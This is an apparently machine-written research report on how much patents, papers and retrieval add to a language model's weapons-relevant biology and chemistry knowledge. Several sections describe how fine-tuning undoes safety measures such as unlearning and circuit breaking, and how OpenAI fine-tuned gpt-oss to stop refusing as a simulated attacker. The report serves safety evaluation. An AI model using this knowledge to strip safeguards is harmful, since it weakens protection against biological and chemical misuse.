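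## What do patents contribute, and what do they withhold?

Patents contain millions of descriptions of chemical and biological experiments, including industrial work that companies might otherwise have kept secret. But inventors write patents to secure legal rights, so they are less useful as instructions than their level of detail suggests. About a sixth of the experiments described in US chemistry and biology patents never took place, and failed experiments rarely appear. Nobody seems to have published a test of what weapons-relevant knowledge a language model would learn from patents.

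### The patent bargain

*Prophetic Patents* (Freilich, 2019) explains that the law gives inventors temporary exclusive rights in return for a published description of their work. Without this exchange, inventors might never reveal what they could keep secret, and other scientists could not build on it.

US law requires a patent's description to have enough detail for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention, a standard called enablement. The description must also show that the inventor had the invention in mind when applying. An inventor can meet both standards without having made anything, if the description is clear enough.

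A good drawing of a machine often meets both standards. A drawing of a molecule is less helpful, because it doesn't show how to make the molecule or what it is good for. When chemistry patents multiplied in the early twentieth century, lawyers began to add "examples", short accounts of experiments. Freilich found a separate examples section in about half of the US chemistry and biology patents granted between 1976 and May 2017. Those sections contain about 6.1 million examples, and she classes just over 5 million of them as experiments that someone actually carried out.

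Patents would mainly add worked examples to a corpus. These often give quantities, solvents and reaction times, and some of the work has probably never appeared in a journal. However, the law requires only what a skilled person would need to make and use the invention, so an inventor can leave out anything such a person already knows. Freilich notes that companies still keep some aspects of their patented inventions secret.

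### Claims that cover more than anyone has made

The legally important part of a patent is its claims, the numbered statements of what the inventor has exclusive rights to. Inventors usually want these to be broad, so that a competitor can't avoid the patent by making a small change.

Chemical patents often claim a generic formula. The inventor draws the core of a molecule, leaves some positions open, and lists the groups of atoms that could fill each one. A formula with four open positions and ten options for each covers 10,000 compounds, of which the inventor may have made only a few dozen.

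A formula like this shows a competitor which compounds to avoid, but not which of them work or how to make a particular one. Inventors generally need more examples to support a broader claim, but they don't need one for every compound. Counting the compounds that patents cover would therefore greatly overstate how much practical chemistry the patents contain.

Patents also contain a lot of repeated text. Lawyers reuse standard paragraphs, such as long lists of possible uses, and related applications may share most of their wording. Freilich's data include both applications and granted patents, and she notes that some examples appear in both. If an evaluator trained a model on such a collection without removing the repeats, much of the training data would be legal wording and the same few experiments.

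### Experiments that nobody has done

Inventors may also include experiments they have not carried out, which patent lawyers call prophetic examples. These may describe a procedure, a result or both, and US courts and the patent office accept them as support for a patent in much the same way as real experiments.

The main safeguard is that inventors must describe real experiments in the past tense and prophetic ones in the present or future tense. In 1981, after a judge had complained that prophetic examples mislead the public, the patent office barred them from including results, but it withdrew the ban after nine months.

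Freilich counted prophetic examples by writing a program that checked the tense of about 12.3 million examples in more than 2.2 million patents and applications. In granted patents, 17% of the examples were prophetic. Among granted patents with examples, 24% mixed real and prophetic ones, and another 6% had only prophetic ones. The share with at least one prophetic example was higher among applications, at about 41%.

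The 17% figure is probably a little low. A patent agent checked 100 of the program's decisions by hand and found that it had misclassified six prophetic examples as real and three real ones as prophetic. Correcting for these errors would add about three percentage points, although 100 examples is a small sample. The count also leaves out patents that describe their experiments elsewhere in the text.

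Many prophetic examples look like real data. Freilich read 1,000 of them and found that 41% gave detailed results, usually numbers, and another 17% gave results in general terms. The rest described only a procedure or a list of ingredients.

Freilich also took 100 patents that had only prophetic examples and read one scientific publication citing each. In 99 cases, the publication didn't make clear that the patent's examples were hypothetical. Discover's *Scientists Are Citing Patents for Things That Don't Actually Exist* reports that she and a law professor at Stanford later raised the same problem in *Science*.

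Freilich concludes that prophetic examples mislead scientists. That is likely, but she tested only what the scientists wrote. Some of them cited a patent only to note in passing that certain methods were already known, and they may have understood the patent correctly.

It is also unclear how often the predictions are wrong. Freilich did not test them, and her evidence is indirect. Chemistry and biology are hard to predict, and owners are more likely to abandon patents with many prophetic examples. Adding one raised the odds of abandonment after four years by 9%, and adding twenty raised them by almost 35%. Some owners may have tried the experiment and found that it failed, but companies abandon patents for many other reasons. Examiners don't seem to catch the errors. Freilich read the files of 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples and were at first rejected, and found no examiner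 who had discussed the examples.

The practice also exists outside the United States. The French campaign group Inf'OGM describes a case in which the European Patent Office accepted that a single hypothetical example could be enough in principle. The office still revoked the patent because its owner couldn't show that this example was enough.

A language model learns to predict prophetic results like any other text. A model trained on enough patents might pick up the difference in tense better than a scientist who reads one occasionally, but it might also learn an invented result and later repeat it as fact. Test questions written from patents could have the same problem. Some of the "correct" answers would come from experiments that never happened, and a model could score well by remembering those answers.

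### Inventions that the government keeps secret

Some patent applications never reach the public record because the US government has ordered their inventors to keep their inventions secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) traces these secrecy orders to the First World War. Congress brought them back during the Second World War and made them permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951.

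Staff at the patent office compare each new application with a list of sensitive subjects and send any that match to the relevant government agency, which decides whether publication would harm national security. If the agency decides it would, the patent office imposes a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor and anyone else who knows about the invention from disclosing it. The office will not grant the patent while the order lasts. Breaking the order can lead to a fine, prison or loss of the patent. In peacetime an order lasts for a year, but the government can keep renewing it.

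The patent office's own counts, which appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, show a sharp rise in new orders in fiscal year 2024:

| Fiscal year | In effect at year end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
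| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The unofficial total for fiscal year 2025 is 6,543 secrecy orders. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article evidently updated since publication, gives 102 new orders and 30 lifted, which is consistent with the official total for the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, also gives a total of 6,543 and mentions 18 new orders on private inventors.

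Very few applications receive an order. Squires (2026), the patent office's director, told Congress that the office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal year 2025. If the unofficial count is right, the government imposed about one new order for every 4,700 applications.

None of these figures shows how many orders concern biology or chemistry. The last readable list of sensitive subjects, from 1971, included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The government has since classified the list, and Nestor reports that a later version was released almost entirely blacked out. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) thought most of the inventions seemed to have military uses. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, which fits that view but doesn't rule out work on chemical or biological defence.

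Researchers can also easily bypass the Act unintentionally. An inventor may publish an idea and still apply for a patent within a set period. Nestor argues that a 2013 change in the law widened this exception, especially for publication abroad, so the information may already be public when an order arrives. Researchers who never apply for a patent don't go through this screening.

Governments have found it easier to release secret inventions than to withdraw published ones. *Invention Secrecy Act*, a history of the law, records that the patent office lifted 6,575 wartime secrecy orders after 1945. Nearly 2,400 orders were in effect by 1951.

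Nuclear weapons are the main exception in US law. Under a doctrine called "born secret", information about their design, production and use is classified from the moment anyone creates it, wherever that person works. Discussing it can be a crime even if it is already public. The Department of Energy has called the doctrine controversial. The Invention Secrecy Act is narrower because it holds back only applications that the patent office has not yet published.

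An evaluator who uses public patents is therefore missing some of the most sensitive inventions, which the government has removed. The removals are few, but nobody outside the government can tell how much they matter. Inventors themselves left out most of what patents lack, and studies of ordinary chemistry give a better idea of how much they omitted.

### What is missing from the reactions

Chemists have been training specialised models on patents for years, usually on the reactions they describe rather than the full text. Researchers use software to extract each reaction from US patents and turn it into a short code listing the starting materials and the product. A model trained on many such codes can predict what a reaction will produce or suggest how to make a given compound. The most widely used collection is called USPTO, after the US patent office.

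Counting atoms is a simple way to check whether a reaction record is complete. Chemical reactions rearrange atoms but don't create or destroy them, so both sides of the record should have the same number of each kind. For example, ethanol and acetic acid react to make water and ethyl acetate, a common solvent. If the record leaves out the water, the product side is missing two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom.

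*CompleteRXN* (Vogel, Noordsij and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 4.8% of USPTO reactions pass this check. The average record is missing 8.9 atoms, including 2.5 carbon atoms. By-products are the most common omission, probably because inventors often don't mention them. Other records lack a starting material, give the wrong proportions, or confuse a starting material with a solvent. Some merge several alternative reactions into one.

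These gaps tend to follow the type of reaction. Vogel and colleagues grouped part of the collection by the structural change that each reaction makes. In 96.1% of these groups, all the reactions were incomplete, and in another 3.0%, all were balanced. This pattern is worse for training than random errors, which partly cancel out over thousands of examples. If every record of a certain reaction leaves out the same thing, a model will learn to leave it out too.

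Other errors involve products containing atoms that none of the recorded starting materials could have supplied. *Dataset Bias in the Natural Sciences* (2021) gives examples, which it attributes partly to wrongly reported structures in the patents and partly to the software that converts drawings of molecules into digital form.

*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) warns that procedure descriptions may also be incomplete, and that the same reaction can appear several times with different amounts of detail. A model may therefore learn what goes into a reaction and what comes out, but get only patchy information about the conditions.

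Patents also contain very few failures. An inventor needs to show that something works and has little reason to list the attempts that didn't. A model trained only on successes has no good way to learn which plausible reactions will fail.

Some researchers have tried to fill in the missing failures with artificial examples. *Judging Chemical Reaction Practicality From Positive Sample only Learning* (2019) describes a program that used chemical rules to generate possible ways of making known products, then removed any that appeared among 20 million reactions from papers and patents. The researchers treated the rest as failures and kept 100,000 of them for training. But a reaction may be missing from the literature because nobody has tried it, or because somebody tried it and didn't publish the result. The researchers say only that such reactions are "quite possibly" negative.

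### How much this limits a model

A trained chemist can fill in many of these gaps without thinking, and software can fill in some. Vogel and colleagues matched 206,423 incomplete records with complete versions made with expert-written templates, then trained a model to supply what was missing. The model was right on 99.28% of randomly selected test reactions and 91.71% of reactions chosen to be unfamiliar and especially incomplete. Both figures exclude reactions with symbols the model couldn't process, about 17% of the harder set.

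Its performance fell substantially on USPTO records outside this matched set, which are a more realistic test because the matched records were relatively clean. Adding missing atoms is also easier than working out missing conditions, such as heating time, because atoms have to balance and conditions follow no similar rule.

Models trained on patent reactions have become useful for predicting ordinary chemistry despite these faults, and Vogel and colleagues say that how much complete records would improve them is still an open question. The gaps probably matter least for common reactions, where a model has many similar examples. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* predicts that they will matter most when a model has to handle unfamiliar compounds or find better conditions.

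Experiments can make up for some of what the data lack. The same paper describes Chemma, a system that helped chemists choose conditions for a well-known type of reaction. Within 15 experiments, it found a suitable combination that gave a yield of 67%. Chemma could learn from laboratory results along the way, so its success is weak evidence of how well a model could do from patents alone.

These findings may not apply to a general language model. Fine-tuning on the full text of patents would avoid some of the errors that software makes when extracting reactions, and would include procedural details that the short codes leave out. It would not restore by-products or failures that inventors didn't report. The model would also have to learn from a lot of legal text that the specialised collections exclude.

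### The experiment that is missing

The best-known demonstration of chemical misuse with AI relied on toxicity data rather than patents. In 2021, Urbina and colleagues altered a program for designing medicines so that it favoured toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and they published the result in 2022. *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024) reports that the program proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make or test any of them.

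That experiment was about finding harmful compounds, whereas patents are more relevant to making them, because many of their examples describe how to make something. Ekins, one of the researchers, thought in 2024 that ChatGPT's information on making compounds was too generic, and that training on relevant public data could solve this. He was talking about the models of the time and did not report a test.

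No one seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes an open-weight language model on patents to estimate weapons risk. The WMDP paper set contains no patents or chemistry, so results from it can't fill this gap. Patents might add more than papers do if they contain industrial procedures that a model has not already seen, or less because so much of their text is repetitive or hypothetical.

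An evaluator could begin with harmless chemistry, training one copy of a model on patents and another on the same amount of text from papers about the same reactions. Asking both copies about published experiments would show which had learned more. A few questions about prophetic examples would show whether the copy trained on patents could tell predicted results from experiments that were carried out.

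## What does a model gain from fine-tuning on papers?

Fine-tuning on papers quickly makes a model better at predicting similar papers, but it seems to teach facts much more slowly. The best evidence comes from models pretrained on data filtered to remove a subject. In one experiment, such models still knew little proxy biology after fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens of relevant papers. In another, a filtered model needed only a book's worth of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Neither experiment fine-tuned a strong general model, the kind most evaluators would test.

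### Models that had not read the papers

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on the full data and the others on data from which they had removed documents that their filters flagged as proxy biology. They trained every model on about 550 billion tokens, so filtering changed the content of the training data but not the amount.

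The researchers tested the models on two versions of WMDP-Bio. The robust multiple-choice version has 868 questions and excludes any that three other models could answer from the options alone. The harder version has 1,076 questions, and the model is not shown the options together. Instead, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer and selects the highest. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

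| Training data | Robust multiple choice | Harder format | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strongest filter (words alone throughout) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Words alone for web documents, classifier added for the later mix | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

In the harder format, the unfiltered model beat guessing, but the model trained with the strongest filter did not. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered model kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. It may have learned some biology from documents that the filters missed, or it may be good at ruling out unlikely options. The two filters' results on the multiple-choice test differ by only about 12 questions, too few to show which filter works better.

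Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores. The filters might have made the models less used to the format by removing examples of biology questions, so the researchers trained one unfiltered and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, leaving out any that their word filter flagged. The unfiltered model's score rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered model's rose from 33.87% to 35.83%, so the gap hardly changed.

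In that check, both models gained about two percentage points from practice that was meant to contain no relevant biology, so a gain of that size after fine-tuning on papers would be weak evidence that the model had learned anything from them.

### What the WMDP papers taught them

O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on the WMDP paper set, which includes source material for the test. They trained for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens (more than 200 million words), counting repeats.

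The filtered models still had little proxy knowledge at the end of fine-tuning. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. In earlier studies, such methods had usually failed within a few hundred steps. This suggests that when a subject is left out of pretraining, a model can't easily learn it later from a specialised collection of papers.

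It is harder to tell how much the models did learn from the papers, because O'Brien and colleagues show the scores after fine-tuning as curves and don't list them in a table. The filtered models evidently learned something, since the researchers compare how quickly different versions picked up proxy knowledge during fine-tuning. They also plot the unfiltered model's scores but mostly discuss the filtered models. The unfiltered curve may be more useful to an evaluator, because most open-weight models have probably already been trained on many of the same papers.

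The curves are also averages of four fine-tuning runs that used two methods. An average is a fair way to compare defences, but an attacker would keep the best model. A worst-case assessment should therefore report the highest score as well as the average.

A press release from the University of Oxford (2025) makes a stronger claim than the paper. It quotes Stephen Casper, who co-led the study, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper acknowledges that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, and that other attacks would probably work better. For example, the researchers fine-tuned the models only on documents, and training on questions and answers might have taught the models more.

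### Scores that rise without new facts

Two of the other experiments in *Deep Ignorance* help to separate new knowledge from other reasons for a higher score.

In the first, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with general Wikipedia text instead of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores on proxy biology stayed the same, so further training alone does not raise them. But the Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Text about other subjects is unlikely to have taught those models much proxy biology, so they must have had most of the knowledge already, and the fine-tuning made it usable again.

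If a developer has tried to make a model forget a subject and the model's scores jump after fine-tuning on papers, the papers may have contributed very little. Repeating the test with unrelated text in place of the papers would show how much of the jump came from the model recovering knowledge it already had.

In the second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers so that the biology was wrong, and mixed the rewritten versions into the later stage of training. They hoped this would make the filtered models even worse at the subject, but scores on the proxy tests often went up.

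The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. They add that their rewriting method probably didn't give the models consistent false beliefs. Some correct statements may also have survived the rewriting. Even so, if false papers can raise a score, a rise after training on genuine papers doesn't show the model has learned their findings. An evaluator could use a corrupted copy of a harmless corpus as a control, and count only the extra gain from the genuine version.

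### Medicine as a stand-in

Two other groups studied medicine, which is safe to test openly and a large enough subject for even small models to learn something about. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) counts virology, immunology and infectious disease as medicine, so its subject overlaps with the biology that interests weapons assessors. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages after removing medical content in one of two ways. Document filtering removed whole pages, while token filtering hid or ignored individual medical words and phrases and kept the rest of the page.

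Before any fine-tuning on medical papers, Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. With the most effective form of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering.

These factors describe only pretraining, not how much fine-tuning is needed to undo the filtering. Rathi and Radford measured that separately by fine-tuning each model on PubMed papers until its loss on other medical papers matched the unfiltered model's.

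The study compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal response to a subject. The largest model treated with RMU started with a much higher loss on medical papers than the filtered models, but it fell steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps. Overall, undoing document filtering took only about 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing the best token filtering took about 13 times as many.

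Glarou and Jaggi used a similar method and added a defence they call DETER. They filtered out the most medical documents, then used some of them during pretraining to push the model towards worse predictions of medical text. They alternated these suppression steps with ordinary training on the remaining documents. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed text each model then needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed.

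| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Every model in the study eventually reached the unfiltered model's loss. If a paper has about 5,000 tokens, the largest filtered model needed about 20 papers to get there, and the suppressed one needed about 400. Suppression increased the amount of data needed 20-fold, but 400 papers is still a small collection.

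As the models grew, filtering alone became slightly easier to undo and suppression became much harder. But Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting and a higher rate of token filtering for their largest models, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. They also pretrained each model only once, and caution that the trend may not hold for bigger models or for hazardous subjects.

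Another of their comparisons shows that a model's loss before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of how much fine-tuning it needs to recover. They built two versions of a suppressed 113-million-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, one version's loss on medical papers was 0.47 higher than the unfiltered model's, and the other's was 10.99 higher. The second appeared to have lost far more medical knowledge, yet both needed about the same amount of fine-tuning to recover.

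### Predicting a paper and knowing its facts

The biology and medicine results appear to conflict. The filtered biology models were trained on about 3,000 times as much text as the filtered medical model needed, but still had little knowledge of the subject.

The results probably differ mainly because the researchers measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions with right and wrong answers, while the researchers in the medical studies counted a model as recovered when its loss fell far enough. A model can learn from a few examples how papers are written, which may lower its loss before it has learned many of the facts. This explanation is inferred from separate experiments, none of which was designed to test it.

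Loss allows this because it is an average over every token. Suppose that 5% of the tokens in a set of medical papers carry specific facts, such as the name of a drug, and the other 95% are ordinary scientific prose. Imagine that an unfiltered model has a loss of 5.0 on the factual tokens and 2.4 on the rest:

0.05 × 5.0 + 0.95 × 2.4 = 2.53

After a little fine-tuning, a filtered model might have a loss of 6.0 on the factual tokens and 2.34 on the rest:

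0.05 × 6.0 + 0.95 × 2.34 ≈ 2.52

On average, the filtered model now predicts the papers slightly better than the unfiltered model, but it typically gives the correct fact only about 37% as much probability. A tiny improvement on the common words outweighs a large gap in knowledge when the scores are averaged. The numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any text in which most words carry no specialised facts.

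The comparison in the medical studies also favours the filtered model, because only that model is fine-tuned on PubMed papers. The unfiltered model it has to match was trained mainly on educational web pages, so part of the filtered model's gain is familiarity with the format of a research paper. A fairer comparison would fine-tune both models on the same papers and check whether a gap remained.

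Other results also suggest that a model can learn the form of medical writing without its content. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to answer questions in a chat format, without fine-tuning them on PubMed. Some of the filtered models gave fluent but nonsensical answers. One attributed botulism, a type of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, took "cold" to mean low temperature and explained the difference in degrees.

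Filtered models also recognised medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones. But in a test on small models, those with token filtering were clearly worse at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. They had apparently learned what medical writing looks like, but not enough to sort it by subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues (2025) had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Fine-tuning undid the effects of this filtering almost as easily as it changed an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering gives lasting protection only against behaviour that requires precise knowledge. A model can produce toxic text, or try to comply with a harmful request, without knowing many specific facts. If this explanation is right, it fits the idea that fine-tuning changes how a model writes much faster than it adds facts.

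### Other reasons for the difference

The experiments differ in other ways, which might account for some or all of the gap.

The filtered medical models may have had less knowledge to recover, because medicine comes up in many documents that are mainly about something else. Rathi and Radford found that about 77% of the documents in their training data had at least one medical token, but their document classifier labelled only 18% as medical. A model trained after document filtering was therefore still trained on a fair amount of medical text. The proxy biology in *Deep Ignorance* is a narrower subject, and the filters there removed enough of it to bring one score down to chance.

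The medical models also had less to learn to match an unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model had about a seventh as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance* and was trained on far less text. An unfiltered model of that size has little medical knowledge.

Glarou and Jaggi measured both their models' loss on papers and how much probability the models gave to correct answers on four sets of medical questions. They kept fine-tuning their two largest models well after the suppressed versions had matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed. At the end, the suppressed versions still did worse on the medical questions than models that had only been through document filtering.

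This shows that a model can match the unfiltered one at predicting papers and still be behind other models at answering questions. It doesn't settle whether the two measures improve separately, because the suppressed models also remained worse than the filtered ones at predicting papers. The measures may have improved together, with suppression delaying both.

### How to tell which explanation is right

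Researchers could test the explanation with the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues have released. They could repeat the fine-tuning and, at regular intervals, measure the model's loss on papers it wasn't trained on and the share of factual questions it answers correctly. If style recovers first, the loss should approach the unfiltered model's level early, while the answers improve much later or not at all. If both recover together, the explanation is wrong, and the difference must come from the models, the filters or the subjects.

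Glarou and Jaggi already have the data for a quicker check. They could look up each model's results on the medical questions when its PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's. If its results also matched the unfiltered model's at about that point, loss would look like a reasonable measure of medical knowledge after all.

A third test would separate style from content more directly, by fine-tuning a filtered model on papers from an unrelated field, such as astronomy. These papers have much the same structure and many of the same stock phrases as medical papers, but contain almost no medicine, so any improvement in predicting medical papers would come mostly from style. The researchers could also calculate the loss separately for names, numbers and technical terms, as in the invented example above.

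Until someone runs such tests, evaluators shouldn't treat a fall in loss as evidence that a model has become more dangerous. They also shouldn't assume that a model that learned little from the papers is no more dangerous than before. It may still have become better at reading papers, which could matter if its user can supply the right ones.

### Models that already know the subject

The researchers filtered pretraining data as a safeguard, then fine-tuned the models to test how well that safeguard held up. But an attacker would have no reason to start with a filtered model if a more knowledgeable one was available.

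O'Brien and colleagues compared their unfiltered model with other open-weight models of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, scored 64.63% on the robust multiple-choice test and 46.28% in the harder format. OLMo-2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 58.29% and 42.94%. Their unfiltered model scored about 43% and 36%. They had stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full public test so that they could put more resources into the filtering experiments.

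Llama led by about 21 percentage points on the robust test, almost three times the difference that the strongest filter made. Its developers had trained it on far more text and adjusted it more carefully, without fine-tuning it on the WMDP papers. Today's open-weight models are even stronger. Someone who wanted a model with more proxy knowledge could therefore gain more by downloading a better general model than by restoring what filtering had removed from a weak one.

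It is less clear how much papers would add to a model like Llama, which was probably trained on many of them. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model is the closest test, but it started with much less knowledge. A stronger model has less left to learn from the same papers, although it may also learn faster.

Rathi and Radford built a classifier from a pair of small language models to label medical tokens. Replacing half of the models' general training text with PubMed papers had little effect on the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The score rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on one set of documents and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. Nearly doubling the size of the models raised the two scores to 0.844 and 0.885.

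The classifier only had to recognise medical text, which takes much less knowledge than answering questions about it, and the models were tiny by current standards. But the result suggests that more specialised text doesn't necessarily make a model better at a specialised task, and that a larger model may help more.

Using a larger model could also help an attacker. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less medical fine-tuning to recover, relative to the computing power used to pretrain them. They also warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. If so, a short fine-tuning run on well-chosen papers could teach large models more than these experiments suggest. The largest model in any of the three studies had 6.9 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many.

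## Is training on papers better than looking them up?

On current evidence, training on papers is not better than looking them up. Language models answer questions about a text much better when given the relevant passage than after training on the text alone. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss also relied on question sets and web browsing rather than a bulk corpus of papers. Knowledge stored in the weights may still help a model search well or connect findings from many papers, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

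### Two ways to use a paper

Unlike training, retrieval does not change a model's weights. A program cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the user's question into numbers the same way, picks the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the model's input. A model with a web browser instead writes its own searches, reads the results and searches again.

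*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each. The questions were harmless, and each was meant to require several facts. One set covered general science, and the other covered events in 2024, after the models' pretraining data ended. The table gives scores averaged across the three models.

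| Questions | No help | After training on the text | With passages looked up | After training on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (guessing scores 12.5%) | 37.1% | 37.9% | 64.4% | 82.7% |
| Events of 2024 (guessing scores 25%) | 29.3% | 34.7% | 69.3% | 84.3% |

Training on the text added about one percentage point in biology, while looking up passages added about 27. The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of training, because Yang and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and heavier training might have taught the models more.

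Training on questions and answers gave the highest scores, but some of that gain probably came from practicing on questions similar to those in the test. For the 2024 events, two language models wrote questions from the same passages. Yang and colleagues trained on one model's questions and tested on the other's, so the two sets probably shared many answers.

Other research supports this. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) cites evaluations in which retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning, both for facts the model had already seen and for new ones. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) describes the usual result of training on raw documents as "shallow memorization", which leaves a model unable to recall the facts reliably or reason with them.

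A model pretrained on a paper may still do much better when it can look that paper up. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, then let them look up either new documents or ones from their own training data. Looking up familiar documents gave 72–92% of the improvement that new ones gave. However, the models were small, and the tests used general web documents and fairly easy questions.

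### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar comparison on proxy biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They gave their models the 1,000 questions that Claude had written from paper abstracts, first closed-book and then with the relevant abstract in the input. With the abstract, the models trained on filtered data did well, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had left them with much less knowledge of the subject, but they could still use information supplied in the input.

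Circuit breaking did better on the open-book test, where models with this defence often failed to give the right answer even when it was in the prompt. But O'Brien and colleagues then combined the test with fine-tuning on the WMDP paper set, and none of the defences worked.

The test shows that filtering can't stop a model from using a text that someone gives it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model would help that person. The questions were meant to be easy for anyone with the abstract, so even a model with a perfect score has only done what its user could do by reading one paragraph. This supports the researchers' remark that a person with the same search tool could go straight to the source.

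The test also gave each model the right abstract, whereas a real user, or a model with a browser, has to find the right paper among millions. Abstracts are short and written to be clear. Extracting a procedure from a long paper and its supplements is harder, and a model might help more with that.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published its worst-case test alongside gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. The attacker could collect data on harmful subjects and do substantial further training, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

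Wallace and colleagues simulated this attacker with reinforcement learning, on the training system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They trained gpt-oss not to refuse and to alternate between reasoning and web browsing. To teach it biology and chemistry, they used public and internal question sets, some made with outside experts. They also used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to insert mistakes into laboratory protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They note that assembling some of this data took more expertise than a beginner would have.

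The fine-tuned model could therefore use the scientific literature mainly by looking it up. OpenAI did not continue gpt-oss's pretraining on a large collection of papers, so the test does not directly measure what that would have added.

Four of OpenAI's tests had human expert scores for comparison. The table combines figures from the study and the gpt-oss model card.

| Test | Expert scores | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
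|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median), 54% (80th percentile) | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols that experts had used themselves | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

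The model did well on tasks it could answer in text from known information, but worse at working out why an experiment had failed. After extra training aimed at that weakness, it still did worse than the experts on published protocols. Having several copies of the model vote on each answer didn't help either.

OpenAI mainly compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of biological capability. A model at the High level could give beginners meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on the multiple-choice test and below it on the other three. In the model card, however, o3 is ahead on the multiple-choice test too. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded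 that gpt-oss had not reached High.

That conclusion covers both biological and chemical risk, but every capability test in the table is about biology. The training data included chemistry, but OpenAI reported no separate chemistry score.

Closed models have improved since then. In April 2026, SecureBio assessed a pre-release GPT-5.5, and it exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's question-based tests. Matching o3 was reassuring in August 2025, but it would be much less reassuring for a model released now.

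Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking on OpenAI's own tests, but ran those three models without browsing or malicious fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with the other models. Fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did best, but its lead was often small, and on the long written answers it was within the margin of error of all three. When they tested the released gpt-oss without browsing, another open-weight model usually scored as well or nearly as well. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk.

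### Where the improvement came from

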